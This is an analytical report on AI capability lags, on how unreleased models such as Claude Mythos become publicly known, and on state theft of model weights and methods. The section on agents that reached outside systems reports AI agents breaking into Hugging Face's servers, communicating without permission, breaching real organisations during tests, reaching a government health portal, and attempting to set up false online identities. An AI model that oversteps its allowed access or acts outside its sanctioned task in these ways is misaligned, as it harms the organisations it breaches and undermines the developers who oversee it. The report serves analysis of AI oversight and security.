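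Rivals copied the method behind o1 much faster. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, 130 days later. On the WeirdML benchmark, R1 was the first capable open-weight reasoning model, though it did not catch up. By early March 2025, less than six months after o1-preview, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba had also released reasoning models.

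OpenAI announced o3, its next reasoning model, on 20 December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. In December 2025 DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 146.5 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 147.3 for o3, a difference well within the measurement error. DeepSeek therefore took about four months to produce a reasoning model and about a year to roughly match o3.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave 13 large American firms access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to a post that Mediafax reproduces. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to complete AISI's simulated network attack, after Mythos Preview. OpenAI was at most about three weeks behind, measured from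 the date the 13 firms got access.

Models that finish the same simulated attack can still differ in ability. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, according to the post in Mediafax. Weaker rivals lagged for far longer. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through the network attack in June, and six months after April the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index still scored below both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI declined to infer from the 4-to-7-month lag it reported when open-weight models would reach the level of Mythos Preview.

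### Why the gaps have been small

Companies train on chips from the same few suppliers, and firms that cannot buy the best ones have often rented them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* describes Asian data centres that rented compute to Chinese developers. Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases when the United States tightened its rules on such rentals in 2026.

Knowledge also spreads through publication. DeepSeek published R1's training method along with its weights, so other companies could use both. Developers elsewhere have also learned directly from released models through distillation, and Anthropic strengthened its defences against this in October 2026. Tom's Hardware suggests that less access to chips and to rivals' outputs could widen the Chinese lag from between three and six months to about nine. This is a forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days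 behind in November 2026. If the lag does grow after these restrictions, that would be good evidence that chip rentals and copying had kept it short.

Similar methods also help rivals keep up with the leader. Companies hire from the same pool of researchers and build on the same earlier work, so they often try the same next step. That may be why OpenAI could follow Mythos Preview with a comparable model within weeks. That is too little time to train a new model in response, so OpenAI must already have been working on its own.

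If a surge stayed inside one company, rivals would lose only some of what keeps gaps short today. They could not distil a model that nobody outside the company could use, and the company would not publish its methods. But rivals would still buy similar chips and explore similar ideas. Past lags can't be used to estimate how much those two factors alone would limit the gap, because the rivals in those cases could all study the leader's products.

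### Whether a surge would widen the gap

Small gaps suggest that rivals would soon follow the leader into a surge. If a rival a few months behind starts its own surge with equal chips, it stays a few months behind.

A compounding lead widens the gap only if rivals keep their old speed. With L for the leader's head start in months and s for its speed-up, as before, the leader has made s × t months of ordinary progress after t months of its surge. A rival at the ordinary pace gets there L + s × t months after the surge began, so

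lag after t months = L + (s − 1) × t.

If the leader starts two months ahead and doubles its pace while rivals continue at the ordinary pace, the rivals would trail by 8 months after half a year and 14 months after a full year. If the leader moved at five times the ordinary pace, they would trail by 26 months after half a year.

Recent releases offer a rough test. METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025. If OpenAI had kept to its old pace, it should have been about a year behind by autumn 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it a 99% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI may have accelerated as well, METR's estimate may be too high, or most of Anthropic's gains may still have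 been in its three unreleased models. The comparison is therefore evidence against a large lead in released models, but it provides little evidence about a lead in unreleased ones.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 later pulled ahead. It came out on 9 November and scored 174, five points above the previous record, which equals three to four months of progress at the previous year's pace. Bogaart and colleagues say AI contributions to research could be accelerating progress, but Fable 5.2 is only one data point. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 still led all other released models on the index Raschka uses, but 24 days is well short of the seven weeks a leading model typically stays ahead.

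A sudden jump in one skill can also open a gap that nobody has measured. In late 2026 AISI tested models on a harder simulated network that it had spent five months building. The designers planted no route in, so models had to find their own. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI has said it will test other companies' models on the network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Until it does, nobody outside the companies knows whether OpenAI's lead in this skill is a few weeks or many months.

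The size of the lead also affects how much a company or government could slow down without falling behind. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian), a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI recounts asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, which suggests that even measuring the lag accurately would not settle the policy question.

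### What public releases leave out

Public lags miss the models that companies hold back, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the gap between having a model and releasing it has varied widely:

| Model | Earlier date | Public release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Announced 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Anthropic's Mythos | Held back from February 2026 | June 2026 | about 4 months |
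| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Available to partners 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |

Even these intervals are probably too short, because o3 and Gemini 4 Argon must have been in use inside their companies before the dates shown. The version of o3 that OpenAI released may also have differed from the one it announced.

To get from a public lag to a real one, let h₁ be the time the leader holds a model before release and h₂ the time the rival holds its matching model. Then

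real lag = public lag + h₁ − h₂.

If both companies keep their models in-house for equally long before release, the lag measured from public release dates is correct. Anthropic had Mythos Preview by February and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, so OpenAI was at most two to three months behind that February date. If OpenAI had already been using GPT-5.5 in-house for a month, the real lag was one to two months, and if it had been using it for longer, there may have been hardly any lag. OpenAI has not published the date it began using the model in-house.

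A surging company would have more reason than usual to hold models back, so public lags would be less reliable than they are now. If it kept a model in-house for eight months and a rival released a matching one a month after finishing it, a public lag of two months would be a real lag of nine.

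## Incidents in which unreleased models became known outside

Outsiders sometimes learn of a model before its maker releases it. The delay before they do is the closest thing to a measurement of N, the time until outsiders notice a surge. For each model, the delay runs from its first known use inside the company to when the public first has good reason to believe it exists. Both dates are approximate, because companies seldom publish when staff began using a model, and some customers, testers or officials usually know about it before the public does.

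### Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

Mythos is the best-documented case because Anthropic later published the date its staff began using the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on 24 February. Because early signs during training had suggested that the model would be very capable, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing its behaviour before allowing widespread internal use, which it had not done with any earlier model.

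The public learned of an unreleased Anthropic model on 26 March through a mistake with the company's website. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, that a draft announcement was in a data store that anyone could search. Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge had each found the material, which included nearly 3,000 unpublished files, mostly unused images. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that Anthropic's publishing software made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. Anthropic blamed human error, closed the store after Fortune contacted the company, and confirmed that it was testing the model.

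Readers of the draft learned the model's name and that Anthropic had finished training it. They also learned that it was larger than the Opus models, until then the company's biggest, that it was expensive to run, and that it scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding and cybersecurity. Anthropic planned to give it first to organisations that defend against cyberattacks. None of this would have helped a rival build the model or shown how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Anthropic addressed the pace of its research in the System Card twelve days later. It accepted that the model's gains were above the earlier trend but attributed them to something other than AI speeding up its research, though with less confidence than for any previous model. Outsiders therefore knew that capability had jumped but had to rely on Anthropic's explanation of the cause.

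Some people outside Anthropic already knew about the model. By 26 March a group of "early access customers" was trying it, and NDTV, summarising an Axios newsletter from about that time, reported that Anthropic had privately warned government officials about it. These people apparently kept quiet, or at least no press report came from them before the press reported on the data store. A company can evidently share a secret with some outsiders for a few weeks without it reaching the press, although nobody knows how many outsiders knew in this case.

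On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and restricted it to partners in a defensive programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners besides Anthropic, while the post that Mediafax reproduced listed 13 firms. About 40 more organisations got access. On the same day a source told the news site Axios that OpenAI was finishing a similar model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) says that model would go only to a small set of companies. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days later, so the source may have meant that model or a restricted version of it. News of one company's model brought out news of a rival's, and this is likely to happen again if a surge becomes known.

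Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the restricted model regularly since the day it was announced. The forum exists to gather information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents, but The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group got in through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed the rest of what it needed from Anthropic's past practices. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group had learned some of those practices from data stolen earlier from Mercor, a company that supplies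 AI developers with training data.

Anthropic said it was "investigating a report" of unauthorised access through a vendor, which suggests that it learned of the access from Bloomberg. It found no evidence that the access had gone beyond that vendor's systems. The group could use the model but did not have its weights, and reportedly did not use it for hacking. Two weeks of use by a few people is probably too little to train a good imitation. But the group had access to the model before CISA, the American government's cyber defence agency (Tech Brew, *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, 2026).

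David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". He also thought China must already have got in, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the forum had done so.

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 went to the public and Claude Mythos 5 remained restricted.

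| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first known internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff begin using an early version | 0 |
| 26 March | Fortune reports the draft announcement | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model; the unauthorised group gains access | 42 |
| 21 April | Bloomberg reports the unauthorised use | 56 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 105 |

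The data store exposed the model only twelve days early, because Anthropic was already about to announce it. The draft announcement had headings and a publication date. Both Mythos leaks came from preparations to let other people use the model. Without a planned launch there would have been no draft announcement, and without partners and vendors the forum would probably have had no way to access the model. A company that meant to keep a model for its own research during a surge would create fewer opportunities for leaks like these.

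### OpenAI's reasoning project, 2023 to 2024

An earlier case shows that outsiders can know a project exists without learning much about it. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that staff researchers had written to the board about a possible breakthrough. The project was called Q*, and with enough compute its model could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the claims, and a source told The Verge that the board had never received the letter. Altman then partly confirmed the story by calling it an "unfortunate leak".

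In July 2024 Reuters reported, citing an internal document, that the project was now called Strawberry and that OpenAI wanted it to improve its models' reasoning. How it worked was a closely kept secret even inside the company. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first product of this research, on 12 September 2024, 295 days after the first Reuters story.

Rivals therefore had almost ten months' warning that OpenAI was making progress on reasoning. None of them released a comparable model first, and DeepSeek's R1 followed only four months after o1-preview. One explanation is that the rumour was of little use without the method, since outsiders spent months guessing what Q* was and much of the guesswork was wrong. But OpenAI may have had little more than a promising early result in November 2023, leaving rivals nothing to match yet, and other companies may have been working on the same idea regardless.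 The case is weak evidence that rivals do not quickly copy or match a project once they notice it. It is more relevant to projects whose method stays secret than to a surge, where the general recipe (have AI do the research) is already common knowledge.

### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026 unreleased models also came to outsiders' attention by reaching their systems. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its agents, which had been taking part in a test of their hacking skills, were probably responsible. METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

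24ur's *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, a Slovenian news report, says OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models, one of them not yet released, had broken into Hugging Face's servers. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, describes an "internal research model" as central to the incident and notes that OpenAI quarantined it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, also attributes the attack to unreleased models.

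Hugging Face told the public about the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents had done it. At that point, outsiders knew only that somebody had broken into Hugging Face. They learned that an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI told them, and it is unclear whether Hugging Face could have worked that out alone. OpenAI could have known earlier. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams saw the models communicating without permission in late May, seven or eight weeks before the company traced the attack, and that nobody told more senior staff how significant this was.

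Casar's letter went to Anthropic, which had a similar problem. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. One of the models was internal. Casar had asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a company involved in the tests, had seen anything unusual before 23 July. Anthropic did not address the question in its reply. Outsiders can date an incident from its effects, but they depend on the company to find out when it first knew.

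In another case, an AI company's agents reached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about this roughly twelve weeks later. Whether or not the agents ran on an unreleased model, the delay shows that a company's agents can reach an outside organisation's systems without that organisation knowing for months. If the portal's operators noticed anything odd at the time, they presumably did not connect it with an AI company.

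Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that government testers at AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during their own cyber tests, including attempts to set up false online identities. Most involved Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already released to selected users, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Unlike the Mythos leaks, exposure through an agent's break-in requires only that agents can reach the internet, not a planned release or an employee who talks. A surging company would probably run even more agents than the roughly 30,000 that Anthropic had at work in 2026. However, the incidents have given companies a strong reason to cut their agents off from outside systems, and a company worried about secrecy would have a second reason. Such incidents also reveal little about a surge, because an organisation that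 suffers a break-in can see that the attacker is capable but can't tell how quickly the attacker's maker is improving its models.

### Models that companies revealed themselves

Companies often disclose unreleased models themselves. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2" in a 186-page risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, that staff used both heavily for coding and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A model kept in-house to do research is close to what a company would have at the start of a surge.

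The report covered events up to 15 July, so Model 2 had existed for at least 30 days before the public heard of it. The wait could have been much longer, because Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If each report stops a month before publication, a model that staff begin using the day after the cut-off will not appear until the next report, four to seven months later. Anthropic's policy requires an earlier update if it releases a significantly more capable model, but this doesn't apply to a model it never releases. In the growth models, seven months would be enough time for much of a surge.

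Companies also reveal models because they want credit for what the models have done. On 8 September, five days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that a more powerful unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) treats the announcement as a sign of how quickly breakthroughs were following one another. Mills describes a similar case at Anthropic, where a staff mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after working with a version of Claude that the public could not use.

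Announcements like these help a company attract customers, investors and researchers. Rivals learn that a capability is within reach, but not how to reach it, and the company chooses when they find out. During a surge, a company might decide that the attention was no longer worth having and stop announcing such results. Outsiders would then lose what has lately been one of their best sources of information about unreleased models.

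Some traces of unreleased models come out by accident and are hard to interpret. Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới*, a Vietnamese news report, describes several from October and November 2026. Users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, found an unannounced model called GPT-6.2 Astra in their usage statistics. In one account it had handled 19.8% of requests in the week to 1 November, which led people to think that OpenAI was testing it on a sample of customers. Someone found a hidden label for "Mythos 5.5" in the code of Anthropic's website, which was gone by the next day. An entry for "Claude Fable 5.5" appeared briefly in an open-source tool after the tool detected that name in the catalogue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

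The first trace was accurate, since AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra. The other two are doubtful. Anthropic's next releases, on 9 November, were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so the labels may have referred to a later model or to none. One supposed leak was fake. Somebody presented a set of files on Hugging Face as an unfinished version of the next Mythos, but they probably contained random numbers. Because there are so many false reports, outsiders may not believe a true one at first, and may therefore take longer to recognise that an unreleased model exists.

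### GPT-4, which stayed quiet for months

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it on 14 March 2023. During those seven months, the company released ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model that most of the public took to be OpenAI's best.

More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates saw a demonstration in September 2022 but wrote about it only after the launch. Rumours also circulated, including a widely shared chart that gave the model 100 trillion parameters, a claim OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly dismissed. On 1 February 2023, the news site Semafor reported that Microsoft's Bing search engine would use GPT-4. Microsoft added the model to Bing later that month but described it only as a next-generation OpenAI model. The Semafor report came five to six months after GPT-4 finished training in August 2022,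 and official confirmation came after about seven.

GPT-4 may have stayed secret partly because fewer people were looking. AI companies got much less press coverage in 2022 than they do now, and probably far fewer people searched websites for the names of new models. Mythos, a comparable leap, became publicly known in a month. Two cases are too few to show that secrets are now kept for less time, but GPT-4 is probably a poor guide to how long a surge in 2027 would go unnoticed.

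### How long it took outsiders to notice

| What there was to notice | Began | Public learned | How | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 1 February 2023 | Press report | 5 to 6 months |
| OpenAI's reasoning project | Not known | November 2023 | Press report on a staff letter | Not known; about 10 months before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 | Open data store | 30 days |
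| Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 21 April 2026 | Press report | 14 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | The victim | 5 days |
| OpenAI's part in that attack | 11 July 2026 | Late July 2026 | The company | 9 to 20 days |
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | The company | 3 to 4 months |
| Agents at the Medicare portal | 2026 | 2026 | The government heard afterwards | About 12 weeks |
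| Anthropic's Model 2 | By 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | The company's risk report | At least 30 days |
| Doubling of Anthropic's pace | About October 2025 | November 2026 | METR's study | About 13 months |

The last row is the only one about the speed of research, and it has by far the longest interval. Anthropic gave hints, including signs of acceleration in the August risk report, but outsiders learned the size of the change only from METR's study, which needed Anthropic's permission. By then they had known about Mythos for more than seven months. It seems much easier for outsiders to discover a new model than to discover that a company is improving its models faster than before, which is what would happen in a surge. A larger speed-up might be easier to detect than a doubling, but that would depend on the company producing something outsiders could see.

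The intervals for models probably understate how long a secret can last, because the table can include only secrets that came out. If a company used a model for a year and then deleted it without telling anybody, the table would not include it.

A made-up example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose companies build 100 models and release each after four months, and that each unreleased model has a 10% chance of leaking in any month. About 34 leak before release, after an average of 2.4 months. Anyone who studied only the leaks would conclude that secrets last a little over two months, but with no release to cut the time short, a model would stay secret for ten months on average. The right calculation is

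leaks per month = number of leaks / total months that all the models spent unreleased,

which in the example is about 34 / 344, or 10%. For real companies the numerator is roughly known and the denominator is not, because it includes time spent by models that nobody outside has heard of.

Estimating how often unreleased models become known outside requires a count of all unreleased models, and published dates of first internal use would help with that count. Anthropic published that date for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI published the month it finished training GPT-4, but both did so in documents that accompanied an announcement. Outsiders get no such dates for models that a company neither releases nor announces, and a confined surge would produce models of that kind.

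## Court cases and security reviews on theft by states

An intelligence service can try to steal a company's work before the company announces a model or leaves files in a public folder. A state could therefore make C, the time until outsiders copy the model or its methods, very short without the public or the company knowing. The evidence on how likely this is consists of one long court case, some security reviews that journalists have described, and experts' judgements about which defences would hold against which attackers.

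### Why a surge gives states more reason to steal

In ordinary times, stealing the leader's best model saves a rival country about as many months of work as its companies are behind. In a surge, the saving grows with the lag. Suppose the leader starts four months ahead and moves at five times the ordinary pace, while the rival's companies continue at the ordinary pace. The leader gains four extra months of progress each month, so after half a year the lag is 4 + 4 × 6 = 28 months, and the same theft saves seven times as much work.

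Foreign developers also can't distil a company's best model if it stays in-house, so theft may be their only way to copy it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, think that holding back the models that speed up AI research could widen the gap between internal and public models and make the internal ones more attractive to thieves. They add that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and may be harder. One likely reason is that a company has to run a released model in many more places.

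A stolen model, unlike stolen blueprints, can also do research for the thief. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the scenario that worried him most was China stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. He argued that China could then start its own, even from far behind, and the American lead would vanish. Aschenbrenner was calling for much tighter security, and he wrote more about what a thief would gain from the weights than about the chips needed to use them.

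A government might also want a model for reasons unrelated to research. Daily Sabah reported that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency said unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although American officials said in a joint statement that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Even a state with no AI industry has a reason to steal a foreign company's model if it suspects the model could help others read its secret messages.

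A surge strengthens these motives only if the state knows about it. The doubling at Anthropic is public knowledge because METR and Anthropic have both published their assessments. A company might hide a larger speed-up from the public, but an intelligence service that already had a source inside the company would hear of it early.

Besides weights and algorithmic insights, a state could steal the company's plans, such as how fast research is going, when the next model is due and how many chips the company has ordered. Plans are the easiest to pass on, since a few sentences may be enough. Knowing them wouldn't help anyone build a model, but it could lead a government to direct more chips to its own companies or press for talks. Outsiders would then have noticed the surge but not copied it.

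### RAND's five security levels

The American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. The report grades a company's defences on a five-step scale, according to the most capable attacker they would probably defeat. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale from weights to algorithmic insights.

| Level | Attackers the defences should withstand | What a company has to do to guard insights at this level |
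|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security measures |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Good industry practice, with little effect on daily work |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Formal classification of data, a programme to detect insider threats, separate networks, checks on suppliers |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | Isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
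| SL5 | The same states' highest-priority operations | The same kinds of measure, with still stricter separation of people and information |

The scale describes attackers by their resources, and the same country can appear at two levels. SL4 and SL5 differ in the resources the attacker is willing to commit to one target. A company at SL4 might be reasonably safe from a state that treats it as one target among hundreds. If the state then learned that the company was in a surge and made it the top priority, the company would need SL5.

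Private companies may be unable to reach SL5 alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some measures at the top two levels might not be achievable without government help. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China would probably still get the weights if it made stealing them its top priority. The expert thought that reducing the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project. This is one anonymous opinion from 2024, but it is consistent with RAND's assessment.

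### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The Financial Times attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters account carried by Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify it, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

Brianna Rosen, a former official on the White House National Security Council who has studied the security of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they need against a state like China (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). On this account, their defences can deter criminals but may not stop a sophisticated operation by a state. Anthropic conceded in its August risk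 report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and added that no leading developer had reached the required level (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026).

Anthropic has an interest in saying that nobody does better, and Rosen wants the government to play a larger role. But a company gains little from admitting that states could get past its defences, so that admission is probably the most reliable part of this evidence. The exact rating is less reliable because it rests on two unnamed people. It may also hide differences within each company. For example, Anthropic's new restricted computing clusters may be much better protected than its other systems.

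The ratings concern weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the protection of insights as an addition to the protection of weights, so a company at about SL3 for its weights is unlikely to be higher for its insights. They think a company can reasonably aim for SL4 on weights and stay at SL2 on insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

If a surge began in the next few months, the company would probably go through much of it with about its present level of security. RAND advises companies that may one day need SL4 or SL5 to start planning buildings, vetting programmes and supplier checks now, because these take a long time to put in place. Aschenbrenner likewise thinks that infrastructure for protecting weights takes years to build. In the growth models, a surge could be over within a year.

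Stronger protection could also slow the development of models, according to Rosen, because it means cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and limiting employees' access. Aschenbrenner compares the problem to a tragedy of the commons, because a 10% slowdown hurts one company in its race with the others even though the country would be better off if every company accepted it. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

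Security might slow research less once AI does most of it, because limits on travel and conversation slow people but not AI agents. However, Delaney and colleagues point out that models need wide access to code, training systems and chips to automate research. It is hard to give tens of thousands of agents that access and still enforce a rule that nobody sees more than they need.

### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

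A company has to guard a technique in several places, because it often exists in code, documents, messages and people's memories at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that a thief could take as code or an internal document, or learn from one of its developers in conversation.

Under their definition, algorithmic insights include techniques for improving a model after its main training run and for making a finished model run faster or give better answers, as well as training methods. Four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect:

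- its size and complexity, since a thief can memorise a short idea but not a pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code
- how many people need it for their work
- where it exists, for instance in documents, in code or only in experts' heads
- whether outsiders can infer it from how a released model behaves.

The most valuable insights are often not the ones that are naturally easiest to protect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a compact idea, and participants in RAND's workshop thought that something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company therefore can't concentrate its defences on a few obvious assets, as it can with weights. The main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that fewer people know all of it and fewer computers hold it.

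The RAND team identified 44 ways in which insights could get out. At a workshop in May 2025, 20 specialists, half of them taking part remotely, rated human intelligence and weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the top state services. They judged whether each route was feasible, not how often anyone uses it. The ratings also predate much of the recent automation of research.

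Quantitative trading firms keep their edge, even though their staff told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe it out. He estimates that only dozens of people at an AI company really need the details of any one breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea. If AI agents discover most of the new methods in a surge, even fewer people might know the details, but the methods would still exist in the agents' code and notes.

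The value of stolen methods can be expressed as an equivalent increase in chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which makes software nearly three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer whose methods were a year out of date would gain about as much from stealing the current ones as from tripling its chips. In a surge at five times the ordinary pace, the leader would make 20 months of ordinary progress in four months, and its methods would become about six times as efficient. A developer still using the methods from before the surge would then gain about as much from stealing all the new ones as from a sixfold increase in chips.

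A stolen method's value would not last. RAND's analysis includes an insight's "shelf life", the time until better methods replace it or someone else finds it independently. A leader in a surge would replace its methods faster than usual. But rivals outside the surge would take longer to find those methods themselves, so a stolen method might be out of date for the leader and still years ahead of anything else the thief could get.

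### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets for use in China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

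The files described Google's specialised AI chips, the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card, all used to train large models. Neither the charges nor the verdict involved the weights of any model. The material Ding took is therefore closer to insights than to weights, though the parts about hardware would fall outside RAND's definition.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated in November 2023, in which he said his company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and adapt it to China. Prosecutors said Ding had an intern use his Google badge while Ding was in China, so that he would seem to be in the office.

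| Date | Step in the case |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Indictment on four counts of trade-secret theft |
| February 2025 | New indictment on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage |
| January 2026 | Jury convicts Ding on all 14 counts after an 11-day trial |
| 20 August 2026 | Judge Vince Chhabria overturns the seven espionage convictions |
| 1 September 2026 | Sentence of 12 months minus one day in prison |
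| 19 October 2026 | State Department sanctions Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies |

The jury took only about three hours to agree on all the counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), and the Justice Department presented the verdict as the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. Unlike theft, that offence requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria found too little evidence of this. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as saying that the trial had produced no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

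Timing probably mattered too. Ding wrote in his application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai that he would help China match the international level in computing power. But he applied in late 2023, and Chhabria's order concerned what he knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was copying the files. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* sums up the result as the government having "proved a theft and did not prove a state". The Justice Department is appealing against the ruling, and Ding against his conviction.

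Ding's punishment was light compared with the nearly six years that prosecutors had requested, according to Atkins (2026) in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the standard sentencing range as zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. The judge also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Such a sentence is unlikely to deter someone whom a state has promised his own company.

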